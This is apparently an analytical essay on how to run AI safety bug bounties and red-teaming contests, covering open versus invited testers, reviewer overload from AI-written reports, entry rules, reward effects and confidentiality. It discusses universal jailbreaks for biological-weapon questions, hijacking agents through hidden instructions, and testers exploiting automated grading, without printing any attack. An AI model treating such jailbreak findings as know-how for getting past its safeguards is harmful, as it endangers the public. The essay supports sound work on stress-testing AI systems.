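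An automatic check can reward the wrong entries if its rule is flawed. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports in Anthropic's invited bounty mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Testers obtained long or indirect answers that would have been much less useful to a weapon-maker than their high scores implied. Staff therefore still need to read the top-scoring entries, though this is far less work than reading all of them.

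Some findings that are easy to check, such as universal jailbreaks for biological weapons, are still dangerous to share. An organiser can reduce this danger by choosing questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves, as Anthropic did with the ten questions in its invited bounty. But a jailbreak that also worked on other questions would still be dangerous.

### A fair comparison

To find out whether open contests find what invited groups miss, a company would have to compare two groups that differ only in how their members were chosen. It could invite applications from anyone, vet all the applicants, and choose the 200 with the best records. It would draw another 200 at random from all the applicants. Both groups would attack the same model for the same two weeks, with the same questions, prizes and feedback, and neither would see the other's work. The staff grading the reports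 wouldn't know which group had sent them.

This would show whether vetting picks out better testers, but not whether an open contest is better value, because the main advantage of open entry is that far more people can take part. To compare value, the company should give both programmes the same budget, including staff time, and let the open one grow as large as the money allows.

The company should also compare which flaws each group found, since the totals alone could be misleading. Suppose the invited group found 20 distinct flaws and the open group found 30, with 12 in common. The open group would have found 18 flaws that the invited group missed, but it would have missed 8 that the invited group found, so the company would be better off using both.

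The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. The open group found 12 of the invited group's 20 flaws, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the flaws, the 30 it found would be 60% of about 50. The two groups together found 38, which leaves about 12 that neither group found. The real number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy flaws first.

Universal jailbreaks are too rare to be the only measure for comparing groups. About 1.2% of the people in Anthropic's public challenge got the model to answer every question. A company would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group was twice as likely as the other to do this. It would learn more from a smaller test if it counted partial successes, such as how many of the ten questions each person's best jailbreak got the model to answer.

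Gray Swan is well placed to run at least a rough version of this test. It could put the same protected model and the same scenarios in its public and private arenas during the same weeks, then publish which flaws each group found.

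## Can reviewers cope with open submission?

Whether an open programme is better value than an invited one may depend on how much staff time reviewing takes. A language model can write a plausible bug report or research proposal in under a minute, but somebody still has to check whether it is right. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* describes three weeks in early 2026 when the bounty platform's review queue grew by 334%, almost entirely because of poor submissions.

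Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, each takes half an hour to check, and 5% are valid. Staff spend 500 hours to find 50 real flaws, or ten hours per flaw. The company then introduces an entry rule that keeps out 80% of the invalid reports and 20% of the valid ones. Staff now have 230 reports to check, 40 of them valid, so each real flaw takes about 2.9 hours to find.

The rule has saved 385 hours and lost ten real findings, or 38.5 hours saved for each finding lost. That might be a good tradeoff if all ten are minor, but it is a terrible one if they include a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

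Most submissions failed even before language models became popular. Sophos, a security company, has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions (19%) to its public bounty since December 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. The best-documented case of a programme whose success rate fell to 5% also comes from ordinary software security.

### What happened to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, maintains it with a small team. They started a paid bounty in April 2019, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, reports that the share of submissions his team could confirm then fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Many of the rest were what he calls "AI slop". Some were also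 very long. In December 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, mentioned one that ran to 736 lines.

curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to make things up. Stenberg had admitted the drawback six months earlier. Ending rewards would also put off some highly skilled researchers, as Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, acknowledged.

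Money can't have been the whole problem, though. According to figures HackerOne gave curl, other free software projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports over the same year. Stenberg didn't know why curl suffered more.

The bad reports largely disappeared, but the total number of reports went up. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes reports arriving by April at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with some help from AI. Stenberg's team was confirming 15% to 16% of them. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the improved quality than the end of the bounty, because people from more than 20 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

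Better reports can create more work. Staff can close a worthless report once they have disproved it, but a real flaw needs a repair, an investigation of when it first appeared, and a public warning. If that takes another eight hours per flaw, 1,000 reports require 900 hours of work when 5% are valid and 1,700 hours when 15% are. The time spent per real finding falls from 18 hours to about 11, but the total workload almost doubles. In May, Stenberg wrote that handling more than one report a day was taking up almost all his days, and that his wife had started to worry about his hours.

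Reports that fail the test may be useful too. Stenberg describes a batch of 45 findings in which his team confirmed only five vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Under a bounty that counted only vulnerabilities, 89% of the batch would have been invalid, even though 41 of the 45 findings identified something worth fixing.

A ban on AI would also have shut out useful reports. In September, an Anthropic employee, Luna Tong, used the company's new scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called the flaw one of curl's worst in a long time and praised the report, which included everything his team needed to reproduce it.

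### Rules that move the work to testers

Platforms and companies have responded with rules that make each submission more burdensome. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists many of them. Most of the rules in the table were responses to the flood of AI-written reports, but Sherlock's dates from July 2023.

| Rule | Example | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
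| Working demonstration | GitHub has demanded one since May 2026 | Testers who can't prove a flaw without doing harm |
| Limit on reports | Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until one earns a payment | Newcomers with several real findings |
| Deposit | Cantina keeps it if a report is spam, and refunds it after an honest mistake | People without spare cash or a convenient bank |
| Payment threshold | Sherlock withholds payouts from people with too few valid reports, or too low a share of them | Newcomers, and testers who report uncertain findings |
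| Identity check | Bugcrowd has made identity verification mandatory | Testers who want to stay anonymous |
| Block on newcomers | Node.js no longer accepts reports through HackerOne from people without a record there | Newcomers, and the staff they contact instead |

The demand for a working demonstration sounds the most reasonable, because without one the company's staff have to build it themselves. But Oyama and colleagues mention a case in which reviewers closed the security firm GitGuardian's reports of leaked private keys because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. Biological jailbreaks pose a similar problem, since proving that one works may require the tester to extract the dangerous answer. A company could avoid this by accepting a demonstration on a harmless question that its safeguards also block.

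Deposits work because a spammer expects to earn so little from each report. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of earning him $500, or $5 on average. If a language model writes the reports for pennies, he profits by sending as many as he can. With a $20 deposit that he almost always forfeits, he loses about $15 per report on average. An honest tester gets her $20 back even if she is wrong, though she has to trust the reviewers to tell a mistake from spam.

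People often suggested that curl charge a small fee. Stenberg refused because taking payments from many countries would create more work, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, went furthest. It first required a minimum Signal, HackerOne's score for the quality of a researcher's past reports. Since 19 February 2026, people with no score have had to contact the project's security staff on the chat service Slack, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A determined newcomer can still reach the project this way, but staff have to read those messages too.

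GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, split its bug bounty into a public programme and an invited one on 27 July 2026. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the invited one, while a medium flaw earns $2,000 and $7,500 respectively. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) calculates that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level. A researcher can qualify for the invited programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low, according to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026).

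This system selects people by their results, so a self-taught teenager can qualify as easily as a professor. But newcomers earn less for the same work. Someone who qualifies with four medium findings earns $8,000, while an invited researcher would have earned $30,000 for them.

GitHub has also saved staff time by restricting its scope. GitHub's *Raising the bar* generally holds users responsible if they chose to give an AI tool content containing hidden instructions that hijack it. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty might pay for reports of some of the same attacks.

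These changes affect AI safety because OpenAI receives its Safety Bug Bounty reports through Bugcrowd. In 2026 Bugcrowd announced the identity check, bans for people who submit reports in bulk, limits on how fast people can submit, and tests to keep out automated accounts. OpenAI's announcement set no personal conditions, but a researcher who won't reveal her name to Bugcrowd may be unable to take part.

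### Fewer testers, the same attackers

Deposits and report limits don't affect attackers, who never submit anything. To model mathematically what this costs a company, Oyama and colleagues adapted a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which expert researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws.

The company first announces a bounty. Experts then decide whether to take part, based on the bounty and the "friction", meaning the time, money or inconvenience the platform's rules impose on them. Finally, the experts and attackers choose how hard to search. Each person's chance of being first depends on their effort compared with everyone else's.

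An expert's expected gain is her chance of being first, multiplied by the value of the bounty and the reputation it brings, minus the cost of her effort. This gain shrinks as more experts join, so they keep joining until

expected gain per expert = friction.

If the platform adds friction, some experts leave. Those who remain have fewer rivals and search harder, but not by enough to replace the others. The company's costs are

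expected damage from attackers + expected bounty payments + β × total expert effort,

where β is the cost of reviewing the reports that one unit of searching produces.

In the main example, or base calibration, there are ten attackers, a successful attack costs the company 30 units, and the bounty is 20.46. Friction rises from 0.1285 to 0.175, an increase the researchers chose so that the number of experts would fall from 25.81 to 8.79. (The model allows fractions of a person.) Solving its equations gives these results:

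| | Lower friction | Higher friction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts taking part | 25.81 | 8.79 |
| Effort per expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total expert effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that attackers reach a serious flaw first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected damage | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| Total before review costs | 13.10 | 14.28 |

Leaving out review costs, the friction makes the company worse off by about 1.18, because the added damage from attackers exceeds the savings on bounties. The friction also reduces total effort by 5.57 units, which cuts the review bill by 5.57β. The company therefore gains from the friction only when β is above 1.18 ÷ 5.57, or about 0.211.

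β is not a price per report, so that number means little alone. At the threshold, however, the company's original review bill comes to about 44% of its bounty payments. In this example, then, friction pays if the company had been spending more than about 44 cents on review for every dollar of bounties.

The threshold rises with the damage an attack would do. If an attack does 100 units of damage instead of 30, β has to exceed 0.849. Even then, the friction drives out every expert, and it helps only because reviewing reports had become worse than having no bounty. An AI developer therefore has reason to be especially careful about adding friction to a programme for dangerous jailbreaks.

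The answer changes if the company can adjust its bounty after the rules change. In the base calibration, friction then never makes the company better off, because a company that wants fewer reports can offer less money. With β at 0.20, the higher friction raises the best bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. The higher bounty keeps 42% of the experts who would otherwise have taken part, but the company's total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

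There is an exception when people would take part unpaid, since a company can't cut a bounty below zero. curl was in roughly this position in spring 2026, when it paid nothing and still received more than one report a day, so friction might have helped.

The model's most serious limitation is that it contains no bad reports, because every report comes from an expert's search. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which is keeping out spam. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they chose their numbers to match earlier examples rather than measuring them. When they reduced attackers' potential gains to more realistic levels, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.

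They also assume that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. In data they cite from the research institute RAND, fewer than 1% of flaws were found again within 90 days, though about 40% were over 14 years. Losing researchers does less harm if attackers wouldn't have found the flaws those researchers leave undiscovered. The assumption may hold better for jailbreaks, since testers and malicious users face the same safeguards on the same chatbot.

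In the model, each remaining expert's chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so a platform that tracks success per researcher would see an improvement while the company became less safe. This warning seems useful even if the model's numbers are wrong.

Oyama and colleagues also offer a cautious test, under which a rule has certainly helped if its savings exceed the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the number of valid serious reports lost. In the example of 1,000 reports, ignoring any savings on bounties, the entry rule passes if a successful attack would cost the company less than 38.5 hours of staff time. If attackers would find only one in five of the missed flaws, the break-even point rises to about 190 hours.

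### Machine-written work in AI safety

The harm that a flood of machine-written entries does to an AI safety programme depends mostly on how the programme checks them. With Gray Swan's automatic checks, even 10,000 useless attempts would take very little staff time. Gray Swan, Anthropic and GitHub all accept work done with AI but hold a person responsible for it.

Research proposals have no such automatic check. Reading the roughly 800 short forms from the Alignment Project's first round would take 200 hours at 15 minutes each. If applications quadrupled, as Bugcrowd's queue did, the same staff would have under four minutes for each form. Even unhurried reviewers' scores predict future work only roughly, and hurried scores would presumably predict it less well.

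A ban on machine-written proposals would be hard to enforce and would penalise honest applicants who admit to using a language model to correct their English. A short conversation is probably a better check. Coefficient Giving planned a brief video call for small grants, and an applicant who can't explain why she chose her method probably didn't choose it herself. Calling 100 shortlisted applicants for 20 minutes each would take about 33 hours. Applicants who are nervous or speak little English might do worse than their ideas deserve.

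For bug reports, Stenberg has a version of this check that takes less effort. He asks for a first paragraph, written by a human, that explains the problem and its consequences in a few sentences. He argues that a reporter who can't write one doesn't yet understand the flaw.

### Sorting reports without excluding people

An organiser could let everybody submit and use software to filter the reports. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested this on 9,942 reports HackerOne had made public. They asked two large language models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, to decide whether each report was valid. They also trained RoBERTa, a smaller, older model, on most of the reports and tested it on the rest.

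Applying their error rates to the example of 1,000 reports gives a rough comparison:

| Filter | Invalid reports removed | Valid reports lost | Hours of review per valid report kept | Hours saved per valid report lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | None |
| Entry rule from the example | 760 | 10 | 2.9 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 261 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 30 |
| DeepSeek | 417 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 28 |
| RoBERTa | 404 | 2.2 | 6.2 | 92 |

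GPT-5 caught only about 28% of the invalid reports. The trained model caught about 43% and rejected fewer valid ones. An organisation with several years of its own reports might therefore get better results from training a small model on them than from asking a general chatbot.

Results could be quite different on real queues. In the public data 86% of reports were valid, but in curl's worst year fewer than 5% were, and the worst spam may never become public. Newer models may also judge reports better than GPT-5 did. Zheng and colleagues improved the results by giving the models a list of common reasons for rejection, but they tried this on only one type of flaw.

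It would be safer to use the software only to decide which reports staff read first. A valid report with a low score would then wait longer instead of being discarded.

A program can also test the submission itself. About 200 automated jobs check each proposed change to curl's code before any human has to look at it. Stenberg says this is why bad code contributions have troubled curl much less than bad security reports. An AI developer could similarly run each jailbreak prompt several times and pass on to reviewers only those that get an answer.

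Newcomers can also start with small tasks. GitHub allows people who lack the required Signal up to four reports while they build a record. A careful newcomer who is right half the time has a 94% chance of at least one valid report in four, while someone who is right 5% of the time has a 19% chance. But a spammer with 250 accounts can send 1,000 reports, so the limit works only if new accounts are hard to create.

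An AI safety organiser could avoid using staff time on these first attempts by asking newcomers to break a harmless practice system that grades them automatically, much as Gray Swan's beginners' challenges let people learn before a competition. The microbiology student would then earn a human review in an afternoon, without a CV.

However, reputation can bias the review itself. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts, and found that researchers with higher reputations tended to get the better verdict. An organiser could use reputation to decide which reports to read first, then hide it from the person who judges them. The bias would matter more if projects shared reputation data, which Stenberg (2026) expects curl may need (*curl security moves again*). One unfair rejection could then count against a newcomer at every project that used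 the data.

An organiser who receives too many reports, even good ones, can close submissions for a while. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes his team's relief and recalls only one person emailing him a report anyway. He feared a flood of reports in August, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counted only seven in the first week, one of them valid.

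It is too early to know whether anyone exploited a flaw that might otherwise have been reported to curl in July. A company whose chatbot is under constant attack couldn't safely ignore urgent warnings for a month, but it could stop accepting less serious reports for that long. Organisers of prize contests already know when entries will arrive, so they can arrange for reviewers in advance.

The July break relieved curl's maintainers only briefly. By October, Stenberg was describing them as overloaded again, and from 26 October curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help to assess and fix them. Reports of more serious flaws stay private. The change puts users at some risk, since attackers can read about a minor flaw before the fixed version comes out.

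For false statements and many biased answers, which most bounties now exclude, an AI company could let users reproduce each other's examples and group the duplicates. Staff would then read one well-documented complaint instead of 50 separate ones. The company couldn't do this with biological jailbreaks.

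## What rewards and confidentiality do to participation

After a flood of poor submissions, curl stopped paying for bug reports and GitHub cut its public rewards. Google, by contrast, had raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Its rewards had hardly changed since 2013, so the increase offers a rare chance to see how higher rewards affect a bug bounty.

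### What Google got for its money

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) covers 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported to Google in 2023 and 2024, counting only confirmed vulnerabilities and merging duplicates. Wang and her co-authors all had positions at Google, which gave them access to its private records. Google received about 35 of these bugs a month before it increased rewards and about 48 a month in the six months afterward, a rise of 37%.

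Google's average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, and the number of bugs rose by 37%. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in pay, was therefore about 0.21. At that rate, a company that doubled its payments would get about a fifth more bugs. Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug.

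That is better value than it seems, because many of the additional bugs weren't ordinary ones. Reports that Google's reviewers rated as high merit, meaning exceptional quality, rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. (Another table in the paper gives the increase as 4.16 a month, which would make the later figure about 5.7.) Bugs in Tier 0, Google's label for systems where an attack could have global impact, rose from about 1% to about 7% of the total.

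| Kind of bug | Estimated elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The last two intervals are very wide because the numbers of bugs are small. Researchers had found only about six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. For high-merit bugs, the interval for the effect of doubling pay runs from a 36% increase to a 539% increase. The real uncertainty may be even greater, because Wang and colleagues calculated the intervals by redrawing individual bugs at random, which treats bugs from the same researcher as unrelated.

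Average payment is also an awkward measure of price, because it rises when researchers switch to more valuable bugs, even if the rate for each kind of bug stays the same. In two other Google bounties, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards didn't change. The figure of 0.21 may therefore understate how strongly people respond to the rewards a company advertises.

After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent it their first report each month, but a small group of the newcomers were unusually productive in their first six months. They may have been experts who moved from other companies' bounty programs, or people who worked harder because the rewards were larger. The data don't show which. If they moved, other companies lost part of what Google gained, and AI developers who all raised their rewards together would gain less than Google did.

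Veterans accounted for most of the increase in high-value bugs. Some seem to have shifted their attention, since the share of mid-value (Tier 2) bugs fell by about half. Wang and colleagues suggest that bounties attract both professionals, who depend on the income and go where it is highest, and "incidental" researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make a report worth writing.

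### Did the money cause the change?

Higher pay is a plausible cause of the increase in high-value bugs, but Google changed other things too. In October 2024 it launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted people by itself. When Wang and colleagues left out all the cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still became more common. (A large grant to a few top researchers that December may also have kept them away from ordinary bug hunting.)

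The researchers also checked whether the counts jumped in July 2024 itself. The count of Tier 0 bugs did. The estimated jump for all bugs was 13 a month, but chance could explain it. The number of high-merit bugs didn't clearly jump, but it started to grow faster, which makes sense if a good bug takes months to find.

Some causes would be hard to rule out with any statistical method. Google's software kept changing, so there may have been more flaws to find in late 2024. When Google raised the rewards, it also redrew the categories in its reward table, so reviewers may have sorted some bugs differently. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs became less frequent again in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. By then AI tools were changing the work and other companies had raised their rewards, so the later figures are weak evidence about Google's decision.

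Among AI programmes, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is probably most like Google's. *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the programme excludes problems that are easy to find or already widely known. Like Google's researchers, someone who hijacks an agent has a specific flaw to demonstrate, and a larger reward might well persuade her to spend another three weeks looking for one.

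The comparison is weaker for universal jailbreaks. Anyone could start working toward Google's new rewards immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to admit testers first. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000, it may have received more applications without gaining more testers. Google's published maximum for each kind of flaw is also easier to respond to than Anthropic's sliding scale. The comparison is weakest for biased or false answers. People often disagree about whether such reports are valid, so higher rewards might mainly produce more arguments about grading.

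### What bounty hunters want

An earlier study seems at first to contradict Google's experience. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed bounties from August 2014 to January 2020 on HackerOne, where Ng worked. They estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme, which got four valid reports a month. Doubling the bounty would therefore bring in about half a report more each month. They concluded that money wasn't the main motive for most hackers.

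The two studies agree fairly well, because Google's elasticity for all bugs was also about 0.2. They differ on the most serious bugs. Sridhar and Ng had no reliable measure of severity, so they couldn't examine those bugs separately, and they thought this probably made their estimate too low. HackerOne's managers told them that the best hackers were more sensitive to pay than beginners, who were eager for exposure. That is only the managers' impression, but it fits Google's results.

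Neither study measures how many invalid reports a larger reward attracts. Sridhar and Ng note, however, that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones and receive about ten times as many invalid reports. An AI company that raised the reward in a public programme would need to budget for reviewers as well as bounties.

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad et al., 2023) found that rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits to bug hunters, and reputation was one of the least important. The researchers asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their participation, then asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24.

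To rank the factors, the researchers didn't average the ratings, because the gap between "very" and "extremely" important may not equal the gap between "moderately" and "very". They looked only at which of two factors each person rated higher, and gave every factor a worth, π, such that

probability that factor j beats factor k = π_j ÷ (π_j + π_k).

If rewards had a worth of 3 and reputation a worth of 1, for example, rewards would beat reputation 75% of the time.

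Hunters can care a lot about money even though doubling rewards brings in few extra reports, because elasticity measures how people respond to a change in pay, not how much they need to be paid. A hunter might quit if rewards disappeared, yet be unable to find twice as many flaws if rewards doubled. Money can also decide where he works, so a company that pays more may get his best ideas even if his total output stays the same.

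The survey suggests cheaper ways to attract people than raising rewards. Scope distinguished programmes most, because hunters look for places where they have a good chance of finding something. Their biggest complaint was poor communication, including slow replies and disputes over how serious a bug was. An AI developer might therefore gain more from accepting a wider range of findings, or from answering within a week, than from adding $10,000 to its top reward. But these are the opinions of people who already hunt bugs, so they don't show what would persuade a virologist or a social scientist to start.

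### OpenAI's loyalty bonuses

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI changed its security bounty in ways that would suit Google's professionals. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional findings didn't change.

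OpenAI also introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme and bonuses for good reports and for testing new features. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Reporting this flaw would have earned $6,500 under the old rules and could now earn $51,577.

Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. OpenAI's examples imply another 1.15 for the top loyalty tier. If newcomers get no loyalty bonus, a first-time researcher who reported the same account takeover equally well would earn $44,850, about $6,700 less than a top-tier researcher. The gap is much larger at GitHub, where an invited researcher can earn almost four times as much as someone without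 an invitation for the same medium-severity flaw.

The quality bonus is open to everyone, but experienced people will probably win it more often because they know what OpenAI's engineers need. Loyalty bonuses could also discourage the most useful newcomers. An expert who has spent years on Google's bounty would start at the bottom of OpenAI's scheme, and might stay with Google's instead.

OpenAI still has a reasonable case for rewarding loyalty. Veterans found most of Google's additional high-value bugs. Sridhar and Ng also estimated that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, and bonuses for testing new features give people a reason to come back. OpenAI could keep these advantages and help newcomers too by offering a similar bonus for a person's first valid report.

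The announcement concerned security flaws. If OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty still pays at most the $7,500 that Quinn reported in March, the account takeover can now earn almost seven times as much as the best safety finding. Someone who could look for either has an obvious financial reason to choose security.

### Who won't sign

No study appears to have measured how many people stay away from a programme because of a non-disclosure agreement, so the debate about secrecy relies mostly on argument. The agreements for biological jailbreaks are strict enough that some people would have good reasons to refuse to sign.

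A PhD student can't easily build a thesis on results she may not show her examiners. A university scientist may have a grant that requires her to publish. An engineer at a rival AI company would be unable to warn her colleagues about a jailbreak that might also threaten her employer's model. Journalists and campaigners test products to tell the public what they find. Anyone who already studies jailbreaks also takes a legal risk, because if she later publishes a similar method, she may have to prove that it didn't come from the programme.

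A full-time bounty hunter gives up less by keeping findings secret than an academic does, since he was going to sell his report anyway. Secrecy therefore probably shifts the pool of participants towards people who work for money rather than publications. That matters if the two groups look for different things. A hunter stops when he has a jailbreak that qualifies for payment, whereas an academic might go on to study why it works and whether the same weakness affects other models.

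The indirect evidence on whether secrecy deters participation is mixed. Reputation ranked low in the survey by Akgul and colleagues, even though they had contacted many of the hunters through public bug reports, and hunters with public reports might be expected to care about recognition. This suggests that secrecy drives away few ordinary hunters. But learning ranked high, and people learn partly by reading about each other's discoveries. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne report that hackers become much more active in a programme once the company starts publishing the flaws they find. However, the companies that chose to publish may have been better run in other ways, and HackerOne sells bounty services.

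### What others don't find out

Secrecy also affects people who never considered applying. In Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, many attacks that worked on the most resistant model also worked on competing models. A tester bound by one company's confidentiality agreement can't tell other companies about an attack that may work on their models too.

Suppose five companies' models share a weakness, and each company's private programme has a 30% chance of finding it. If the companies share no findings, an average of 1.5 of them will learn about the weakness, and the chance that all five will is about 0.2%. If they share every finding, that chance rises to 83%. Anthropic keeps the right to share what its testers submit, so it could warn the other companies itself, but a tester can't make it do so.

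An outsider also can't check whether vetting works. If a company announces that its invited testers found no universal jailbreak, the safeguards may be excellent, but the company may also have chosen the wrong testers, or few of them may have done any work. An outsider would need to know how many people applied, how many were admitted, how long they worked, and how close they came to succeeding. Anthropic published much of this about its earlier invited bounty, so a company can release such information while keeping the jailbreaks secret. Testers in the current programme can't compile it themselves because they aren't allowed to identify each other or describe their findings.

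### What developers say, and what they could publish

Developers have serious reasons for confidentiality. Once a jailbreak prompt is public, anyone can copy it and try it. Developers need time to train a new safeguard and check that it doesn't block thousands of harmless questions. If the test questions leaked, developers would have to write new ones. Even a jailbreak that no longer works on one model may work on an older one, or suggest a variation that gets past the fix.

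These are good reasons to protect prompts, test questions and the details of safeguards, at least for a while, but not to withhold the number of testers. The point about older and rival models is also a reason to tell the companies that run those models about the jailbreak, because they have the greatest need to know.

A developer can choose among several policies between total secrecy and full publication:

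| What the developer releases | What others gain | Remaining risk or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for applicants, testers, hours and valid reports | Some idea of whether the test was thorough | In a very small programme, the figures might identify someone |
| The type of weakness and how often it worked, without the prompt | Other developers know what to test, and the finder can claim credit | A skilled attacker might reconstruct the method |
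| The working jailbreak, sent privately to other developers | They can test their own models at once | More people could leak it |
| Full details after a fixed delay | Researchers can check and build on the result | The jailbreak may still work |
| Full details after a confirmed repair | The same, with less danger | The company may never declare the problem fixed |

A fixed delay before publication, such as the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues proposed, puts pressure on the company to act. For a biological jailbreak, a company could instead let the finder publish a description early and the full details only after a repair, if at all. An independent reviewer could decide whether the company had good reasons for the delay. The microbiology student could then at least claim credit for her finding.

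AI companies already accept some of these ideas for ordinary software flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software. OpenAI's reports typically include steps for reproducing the flaw, where possible. The company also asks for credit under the name of its security research team, so it evidently values public credit when its own staff find flaws. The policy may not suit jailbreaks, which are harder to repair.

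A company could also measure how many people its confidentiality agreement deters. It could offer half of its successful applicants the usual terms and the other half, chosen at random, the right to publish a description of a flaw after it is repaired. If 60% of the first group signed and 75% of the second, the company would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic invited 405 people to its earlier bounty, enough for such a test. The company would have to mention the looser terms when it advertised the programme, since the people who most object to secrecy may otherwise never apply.
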